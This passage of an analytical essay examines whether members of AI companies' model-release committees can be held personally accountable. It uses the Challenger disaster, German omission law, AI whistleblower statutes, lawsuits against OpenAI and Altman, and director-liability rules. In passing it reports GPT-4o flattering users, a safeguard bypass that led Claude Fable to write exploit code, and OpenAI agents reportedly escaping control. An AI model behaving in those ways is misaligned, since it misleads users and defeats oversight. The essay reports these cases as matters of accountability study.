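The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, describes how they warned Marshall officials the night before the launch that cold weather could freeze the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints and cause a disaster. The engineers persuaded Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, and the company at first advised in writing against launching below 53 °F (12 °C). But the engineers had no vote, and the Online Ethics Center recounts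 that Lund then gave in to pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management and voted to fly. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* called the launch decision flawed. The people who made it did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected after management changed its position. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead if they had known everything. Officials had every reason to claim afterwards that they would have stopped the launch, but if the commission was right, a phone call telling them about the objections could have saved the crew.

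It is harder to say that an engineer should have made that call. The engineers had told their own managers and NASA's project managers, whose job was to pass the warning on. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site who shared their concerns, learned only at the launch that a Marshall official had not reported them to others at NASA. McDonald later told the Commission about the previous night's teleconference. The managers who kept the warning to themselves seem much more at fault than the engineers who assumed it would be passed on.

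An adviser today has less excuse for assuming this. If the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends release and leaves out a member's objection, the member can send it directly to the CEO and ask for confirmation that the CEO has read it. That takes a few minutes, and the CEO cannot later claim not to have known. If the CEO reads the objection and releases the model anyway, the adviser has still done their job.

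### Who can an AI company's staff tell?

After telling the decider, G would naturally go to a director. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, and Anthropic's deciders must share their decision with the board anyway. Telling a director does little damage if the objection turns out to be mistaken, so G doesn't need to be certain. G should have better evidence before telling a regulator, such as proof that the company hid a test result or ignored the board, because that can do much more damage if G is wrong.

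SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some of the people who do this. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies may not use contracts or policies to stop employees from disclosing activities that pose a catastrophic risk or break the law. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that their information shows such activities. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them or someone the company has authorised to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

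The law also requires internal reporting channels, but it has gaps. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law covers only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. It would probably not cover an adviser employed in London or a trustee who is not an employee. "Catastrophic" also sets a high bar, since it refers to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. G's worry about biological misuse would qualify. A tester who thought a chatbot was bad for lonely people's mental health would probably have to show that the company had broken a law.

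Federal law offers less protection. Staff of listed companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. That might help someone whose company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who only believed the model was dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers specifically.

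Penalties and deadlines are weak points too. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for better protection, complained that California's general whistleblower law caps civil penalties at $10,000 per employee for each violation. That is small for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The European Union's whistleblowing directive gives organisations seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond, which is little help to someone trying to stop a release planned for next week.

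These laws permit people to report but do not require it. They still affect how much one can fairly ask of a member, because silence is easier to excuse when speaking up would end someone's career, and better protection weakens that excuse.

Resigning is the most visible protest but may be the least useful. It spares G from taking part in the next decision, but it leaves the model online and removes the one committee member who thought it unsafe. It makes most sense when staying would mean signing something false, or when G has tried every other route and can say so publicly. If G gives only a personal reason for leaving, others won't learn that G thought the model was unsafe.

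### What creates a duty to withdraw a model?

Once a released model starts harming people, someone may have a duty to withdraw it. A member who stays silent in a meeting has only failed to act, so criminal liability depends on whether the member had that duty.

Such a duty can come from having created the danger, as the spray maker did by selling its sprays. English law has a similar rule. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, even if by accident, and then did nothing about it. That rule might apply to the six who approved the model, but it does not obviously apply to G, who tried to prevent the danger, or to an executive who joined the company after the release.

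A member's duty would have to come from their position. The leading German case is BGH (2002), a ruling on three former members of East Germany's Politburo, the ruling party's top committee and the most powerful body in the state. Between 1984 and 1989, border guards shot dead four unarmed people trying to get into West Berlin. Two of the defendants had joined the Politburo only in April 1986, long after East Germany had fortified the border. The judges held that all three nevertheless had a duty to protect people trying to leave, because the Politburo controlled the border and the country's constitution guaranteed its citizens' lives.

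By that reasoning, new directors take on responsibility for the models their company already runs. But the judges tied the duty closely to the Politburo's supreme power and thought it far-fetched that they would extend it to senior officials below that level. A German court that followed them might expect a CEO or a director to act on reports of harm, but not an adviser with no power over the model.

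Philosophers also dispute whether silence can cause anything. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that omissions are "literally nothing at all" and so have no effects. The BGH accepts that an omission cannot strictly be a cause, but calls it "quasi-causal" if the required act would have prevented the result. This is close to the usual test in common-law countries. Stark thinks criminal law has to recognise some omissions as real causes, but keeps causation and duty separate. A duty to feed a cat does not physically affect the cat, though the duty may be why we hold the owner responsible when the cat starves.

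The people who approved a release might try to pass the blame to whoever should have withdrawn the model later. Stark describes a stabbing victim whose wound becomes infected. His doctor, a sworn enemy, withholds the antibiotics that would have saved him. On Simester's account, the doctor's omission may be a further cause of the death, but it cannot relieve the attacker of responsibility. Stark is not convinced, and would let courts consider whether a later failure to act was serious enough to change who should answer for the result. On either view, the six could not shift the blame to the board for its inaction unless that inaction was much worse than their own mistake.

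### "The others would have refused"

Each of the nine silent directors in the earlier example could say that the other eight would have voted down any proposal to withdraw the model. This is the outvoted member's defence, but it is harder to check because no vote was taken.

A Berlin court had acquitted the three Politburo members, reasoning that East German law required clear proof of causation and that nobody could prove an initiative by any one of them would have saved the four victims. In November 2002 the BGH quashed the acquittals and ordered a new trial.

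The judges held that a court should ask what would have happened if everyone who wrongly did nothing had done their duty, rather than if only one of them had. The Politburo would then have voted for a more humane border, the guards would have obeyed, and the four people would not have been shot. The judges gave the same reason as in the leather-spray case, that otherwise every member could escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

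The judges held that the three men had to speak up in the Politburo and propose something achievable. They did not have to open the border, which the Soviet Union would not have allowed, but they could have proposed posting guards closer together to catch people by hand instead of shooting from a distance. East Germany had already done this during state visits and party congresses, when news of a shooting would have been embarrassing. A member of a release body who thinks complete withdrawal is hopeless can likewise propose milder measures, such as going back to an earlier version or limiting access to some customers.

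German scholars largely agreed with the result, but two critics objected. Samson argued that only the members who first made clear that they would not change their position should be liable, not those who then gave up. The judges replied that every member had the same duty. Dencker compared the rule to the bailiff Gessler's order, in the legend of William Tell, that everyone bow to his hat on a pole. The point was that the rule demands a gesture that achieves nothing. The judges answered that legal rules have to be based on the assumption that people will obey them.

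That reply is persuasive when only one course was lawful, but much less so when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the nine directors have received three complaints that may be unrelated to the model. A director who takes the duty seriously might vote to withdraw the model, or might reasonably vote to investigate for another week. So even if a court assumes that all nine did their duty, it can't tell whether they would have withdrawn the model. The Politburo members knew that guards were shooting people, so their duty was clear. A release body may not have such clear evidence until it has met several times.

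There is also some tension in what the judges said about hopeless efforts. They held that a duty to attempt a rescue lapses only if the attempt is certain to fail, and that a very small chance of success may affect how much can be demanded of a person. But they refused to judge the chances by what one member could have achieved alone, so neither concession helps a lone reformer among hardliners much. English judges were not satisfied by a 90% chance of survival in Broughton's case, so they would probably ask what the other members would really have done.

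The judges were more lenient toward people who worked quietly. One defendant, whom they called H, had used his contacts in West Germany to seek small improvements at the border, until the Soviet leadership rejected his ideas in August 1984. The judges thought this might have fulfilled his duty, especially if a formal motion would have ruined a more promising effort. Similarly, a committee member who spends a week getting engineers to block a dangerous feature may have done more than one who demands a vote and loses it 8–1. But the judges added that if H had voted for the Politburo's resolution on the border in June 1985, his quiet work could only reduce his punishment, not excuse him.

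The judges also required the men to risk their reputations and their posts when lives were at stake. They considered that a member's inaction in office could make him answerable for deaths after he left. H, for example, had left in November 1985, before three of the four killings.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

AI companies have much milder problems than the Politburo's, and they can sometimes solve them in days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had limited the flattery.

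Tests before the launch had generally gone well. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

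The testers did roughly what one could ask of them. The deciders misjudged the evidence, since users' approval is weak evidence that a model isn't flattering them. Still, "it feels off" is easy to overrule. A tester who had written "it praised every bad plan I described" would have given the deciders something to check.

OpenAI then acted quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025, finished on Friday, and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The spray maker took more than two years to begin its recall. OpenAI had an earlier version ready and lost little by going back to it. A member who proposed withdrawing a flagship model with no substitute could expect more resistance.

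The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some users try certain updates early, and to announce even small changes. Most important for a dissenter, it promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". An A/B test compares two versions of a product on real users. The company also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, so investigators should now have a decision to ask about.

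The public nearly didn't learn that testers had doubts. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention those doubts. Neither that explanation nor the later one identifies who decided to launch.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. But developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes. The company can delete its own copy, but everyone who downloaded the weights can still run the model on their own computers, pass it on, and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

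Governments would also struggle to contain a model after its weights are released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. The article compares this to the gun lobby's argument that if guns were illegal, only outlaws would have them, and insists that someone must find a way to restrict dangerous open models. Even a partly effective ban would have some value, but it would not remove the copies people already have.

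The same error does far more harm when the company can't withdraw the model. Suppose a flaw leads to two injuries a month and the company takes a month to notice it. If the company runs the model itself and withdraws it as soon as it notices the flaw, two people are hurt. If it has published the weights and people keep using them at the same rate for three years, 72 are hurt. Members who vote to publish the weights therefore also give up the option of withdrawing the model later.

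Publishing the weights also changes what each member can be blamed for afterwards. Under the BGH's test, a failure to withdraw published weights is not even quasi-causal, because the injuries would have happened even if every member had done their duty. The members could still be at fault for failing to warn people or for continuing to offer the file. But nearly all the responsibility lies in the decision to publish, and a dissenter's best chance to act is before publication. G can wait for more evidence before taking a complaint about a hosted model to the board, but has to go to the board before the company publishes any weights.

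### When the government decides

In June 2026 the US government effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using either model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

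The legal basis was export control law, which normally governs the sale of goods and technology abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible, but noted that the government had never used it to control access to an AI model, and that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. He added that barring foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

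The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could help make a cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was obeying the order but did not think a narrow flaw justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

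The order settled whether foreigners could use the models, so for 18 days nobody at Anthropic could be blamed for leaving them available or credited with withdrawing them. Someone there may still be responsible for the three days before the order. According to Sacks, the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions such a request. If there was one, someone at the company decided to keep Fable online and should be able to defend that decision. Anthropic's test results would be a good defence if they were available at the time.

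A report from outside the release body led to a withdrawal within days, so a member in G's position cannot assume that going outside the company is futile. But a member who takes a concern to the government gives up control over what happens next. Someone who wanted one feature blocked might see the whole model withdrawn for reasons that had little to do with the complaint. Kahn reported that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

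A request from the government leaves more responsibility with the company than an order does. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group of partners. OpenAI's leaders could in principle have refused, though after what had happened to Anthropic they may not have felt free to. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new models in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much pressure companies are now under.

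The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic put Fable back online the next day. The government had allowed this but had not required it, so the decision was Anthropic's. If Fable had then hurt someone, the people who restored it could have cited the government's tests as evidence that they had been careful, but they could not have said that they had no choice.

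## What personal liability could members face under present law?

Under present American law, most members of a release committee risk little personally if a model they approved hurts people. Nearly all the rules written for AI penalise companies. Older rules do reach individuals, but mainly those who run the company, and injured people cannot sue under all of them. Some of these older rules don't require proof that anyone's vote caused an injury.

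### The officer who could have prevented it

Under the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, an American court can convict a senior manager of an offence the company committed if the manager had the power to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the manager knew about the offence.

The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about the federal food and drug statute. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or substandard. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich. In 1943 the Court upheld his conviction 5–4, reasoning that the statute covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the shipment.

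John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about them. He asked his staff, learned that a vice-president was dealing with the problem, and did nothing more. When the inspectors returned, they found more signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

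The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in 1975. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do either. Relying on his staff did not help him much, because he had already received a similar warning about a Philadelphia warehouse.

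Sentences can be heavier than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three months in prison for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew about the contamination.

The offence in these cases was the shipment, so prosecutors did not have to prove that a manager's decision had made anyone ill. If a similar law covered AI models, OpenAI's CEO or either of Anthropic's two deciders would struggle to claim that they were powerless to stop a release. A, with one vote out of seven, could claim this more plausibly, and an adviser with no vote more plausibly still. A prosecutor could reply that A could have demanded a delay or alerted the board, but Park had more authority than that.

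The bigger obstacle is that the doctrine only determines who is liable for an offence that a legislature has already created, such as shipping contaminated food. No federal statute makes it a crime to release an AI model with inadequate safeguards. The food and drug statute might, however, cover a model sold for diagnosing disease, because such a model could count as a medical device.

A 1990 California law comes a little closer to covering committee members. It makes it a crime for managers who know of a serious concealed danger in a product to hide it from regulators and affected employees. "Managers" include people with authority over a product's safety or testing, which fits some members of a release committee well. But the danger must fall under a listed agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration or the federal aviation regulator, and the list has no agency for AI.

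### The new AI laws penalise companies

The three most important AI laws for frontier developers impose fines on companies, and none creates the missing offence for individuals.

| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
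| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers of the models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |

A developer counts as large under the two state laws only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so no committee member will qualify. The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems also put their duties on providers and deployers, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) explains.

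SB 53 could still matter to individuals indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable. If the CEO released a model in breach of that promise, the fine would fall on OpenAI OpCo LLC, the subsidiary to which OpenAI assigns compliance in the United States, and not on the CEO, who might still appear in the evidence.

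The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to tying a legal duty to a person. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed this voluntary code, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole arrangement functions. The code suggests a board committee for the first task and a head of research or product for the second. The executive who monitors the work should not also run research or product development.

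This is role-responsibility, and it could help an investigator find the right person to question, though at OpenAI the investigator would have to start with the whole board of the Irish subsidiary. If the arrangement fails, the Commission can fine only the provider, whereas Britain's regime for senior bankers gives named people enforceable duties.

Pending measures in the United States would not change members' liability much. AI companies made voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An executive would not commit a crime merely by breaking a voluntary commitment. But a member who had received an auditor's warning about a weak safeguard could find it hard to claim ignorance later.

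Congress is also considering three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would help injured people recover money from a company, but not from a committee member. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might become useful witnesses. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards that an executive could violate.

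The MONITOR Act could matter more, because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Prosecutors could try to use the Park doctrine against a CEO who released one without approval, but only if Congress made that a crime and not just grounds for a civil penalty against the company.

### Suits that name executives

Under ordinary American tort law, people who take part in a wrong on their company's behalf can be personally liable for it, even if the company is also liable. An injured person can therefore sue a committee member without relying on an AI statute. Holding a senior position is not enough by itself to make a member liable.

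The California Supreme Court applied this to a board decision in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a series of crimes at a housing complex, a resident installed lights outside her home. The residents' association ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court allowed her to sue both the association and its individual directors for negligence. To hold a director liable, she would have to show that the director took part in the wrong or failed to deal with a danger they should have known about, and that a reasonably careful person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

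On that reasoning, A could be sued for voting for the release, while G, who voted against it, would have a good defense. A could still argue that one vote made no difference and that trusting the report was reasonable. The court in *Frances T.* let the claim go ahead without deciding whether any director had been careless.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known attempt to use this route against people at an AI company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and up to ten unnamed employees who they say took part in or authorised a decision to cut short GPT-4o's safety testing. American plaintiffs often sue unnamed defendants and add the names once they learn them from internal documents. Members of a release committee could therefore find out long after a decision that they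 are defendants.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI and Altman be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. He did not decide whether anyone was at fault, and he put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)).

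Another case against Altman has survived an early challenge. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, argues that OpenAI designed its chatbot in a way that fed his delusions. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge ruled that a similar suit pending in state court was not enough reason to halt this one. Here too, the judge did not decide who was responsible.

Florida has made the most direct attempt to hold an executive responsible for releasing a model. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) against five OpenAI entities and Altman on 1 June. It alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the model for one week instead of the months it needed, to launch it a day before Google released a rival model.

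If Florida proves this, Altman could hardly say that the result would have been the same without him, because he alone would have made the decision, against the advice of those who knew most about the tests. The state's claims include negligence, but its consumer-protection claims may be easier to prove. These carry fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and under the statute a violation is wilful if the defendant should have known that their conduct was unfair or deceptive.

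These are still allegations, and some have thin support. The state relies on "information and belief" for everything except the defendants' public statements, which means it does not claim first-hand knowledge. After alleging that Altman overruled the safety staff, it quotes an employee who complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. That complaint supports the claim that staff felt rushed, but not that Altman overruled them. Much of what the state says about Altman's dealings with the board comes from an article in *The New Yorker*, so those allegations do not independently confirm the earlier reports.

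Those claims are still undecided. In September a federal judge returned the case to the Florida courts (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state asked a judge to temporarily halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company had added safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

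Other plaintiffs have not sued individuals. California sued over the attack on Hugging Face in November, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "knowingly" testing models without the necessary safeguards. A company can know something only through its people, so if the case reaches trial, the state may have to identify who knew.

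Advocacy groups took the same approach in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies but no executives. Suing the company makes sense for plaintiffs who want a court order to change how models are tested, since the company runs the tests and can pay for better ones.

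Even a full trial can end without a decision on personal fault. Elon Musk's suit named Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but Musk dropped the fraud claims before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors heard Mira Murati's testimony about the safety board, but their verdict did not decide whether Altman misled her.

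### Criminal investigations

Florida is also investigating OpenAI for possible crimes. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation on 21 April 2026 (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, and their theory is that OpenAI may have been complicit. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

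ChatGPT is hard to treat as an accomplice to the Florida State University (FSU) shooting because it is not a person. A human accomplice would normally need to have meant to help the gunman, and someone who merely approved a chatbot with poor safeguards did not. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier conceded his office was in "uncharted territory" in examining whether a language model could be criminally responsible. In a civil suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

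Prosecutors have nevertheless sought information about individuals, subpoenaing charts of OpenAI's executives, directors and department heads on three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The charts can show who had authority, which prosecutors had to prove about Park, but they provide almost no evidence of intention, which Florida's theory requires. The request doesn't mean that anyone on the charts is a suspect.

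The investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties (Rohrer (2026), *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). These would apply to technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News (2026), *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). His request suggests some doubt about whether present law is enough, and even the new penalties would be aimed at companies.

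French prosecutors have come closer to pursuing individuals. In February 2026 they searched the Paris offices of the social network X in an investigation into matters including sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews because both had managed the platform. Neither the search nor the summonses established that anyone had committed a crime.

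### What directors and officers owe the company

Directors can also be liable to their own company for failing to oversee it. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. They must have acted in bad faith, for example by knowing that they were not doing their job, so carelessness alone is not enough.

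Claims of this kind usually fail, but courts let them go ahead after two disasters. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

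Boeing's board likewise had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A second crash the following March killed 157 more. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the shareholders' suit against the directors proceed, partly because the board had treated the first crash as a publicity problem rather than a safety problem. Both cases then settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so no court finally decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

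A frontier AI company would find it hard to argue that catastrophic misuse is a minor matter for its board. But a board that receives regular reports from a safety group, as OpenAI's can, has at least some system for oversight. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the directors had learned that the model was injuring people and left it online without asking why. The directors could not escape liability simply by pointing to the vote count, because a court would decide separately whether each one acted in bad faith.

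In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The case concerned David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. The judge held that officers must watch over their own part of the business and report serious warning signs to their superiors. He later dismissed the claims against the company's directors. Under the ruling on officers, an officer in charge of biological risk at an AI company would have a duty to pass on alarming test results. An ordinary employee on an advisory group is not an officer and would not owe this duty in the same form.

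A person harmed by a model cannot sue under any of these rules. Directors and officers owe the duty to the company, and a shareholder who sues must do so on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many directors have conflicts of interest for the board to decide fairly. Any money recovered goes to the company, whose losses may include compensation it paid to victims.

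Directors are also harder to hold liable for taking a bad risk than for breaking the law. In 2009 a Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, because judging business risk is part of a director's job. A court might see the release of a harmful model as the same kind of misjudgement. SB 53 weakens that defence for directors who knowingly let a large developer ignore its own framework. The developer must now follow that framework, so the directors would be tolerating a violation of law.

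Under Delaware law, each director who approves an unlawful dividend can be liable for the full amount, even if the dividend would have passed without that director's vote. A director who voted against it can avoid liability by having the dissent recorded in the minutes. No comparable statute covers the approval of an AI model.

Investors will have another way to sue directors once the companies sell shares to the public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June. Under federal securities law, every director of a listing company can be liable if the registration document misleads investors about something important, such as how the company approves its models. Directors can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly and reasonably believed the document. A director who disagrees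 with it can also avoid liability by resigning before it takes effect and telling the regulator why. This rule protects people who bought shares, so a victim of the model who owned none could not use it.

### Who would actually pay?

A member who loses a case may not have to pay personally. Delaware law allows a company to cover the legal costs, settlements and damages of directors, officers and employees when outsiders sue them, if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. If A honestly trusted the report, the company could pay A's entire bill. Employees in California are better protected, because their employer must generally cover losses that result directly from doing their jobs.

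The rules are tighter when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The company can pay a director's legal costs but not the damages or a settlement, because that would return the money it had just won to the director. Its charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Insurance covers most of what remains, and insurers paid Boeing's settlement. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid anything themselves.

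Insurance policies usually exclude fraud and deliberate crime, but often the exclusion applies only after a court has made a final finding. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle while the insurer will still pay, which helps explain why so few cases reach a finding about what a director knew. California also bars insurers from covering criminal fines, or penalties that the state wins under its unfair-competition law, and no policy anywhere can protect a member from going to prison.

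Insurance is least reliable for the kind of disaster that release bodies are supposed to prevent. Suppose a company's directors share a $300 million policy and a model causes $10 billion of damage. The policy would cover 3% of that, and less after legal fees. Some insurers are also trying to avoid the risk. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a clause for directors' policies that would exclude almost any claim arising from the use of AI. Members who are relying on the company's policy would therefore benefit from reading it before they vote.

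## How could a release body be designed so that its members can be held to account?

Current law does not hold most committee members responsible, but AI companies write their own approval procedures and can change them without new legislation. A company that wants to hold members to account faces four problems: a single vote rarely changes the result, members can say they did not know, the records may not show who decided what, and objections can get lost before they reach anyone with power. No single rule addresses all four, and several rules that reduce one problem make another worse.

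### One owner, two or seven?

The most direct remedy is to abolish the vote and give the decision to one named person, who then can't say that the others would have approved the model anyway. Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, an opinion column on a Canadian legal site, argues that organisations need a clear owner of AI risk. When its author raised the subject with executives, they often replied, "We have a committee." The column says that committees can deliberate and recommend, but their members usually have full workloads in other roles, and it may be unclear who owns the result.

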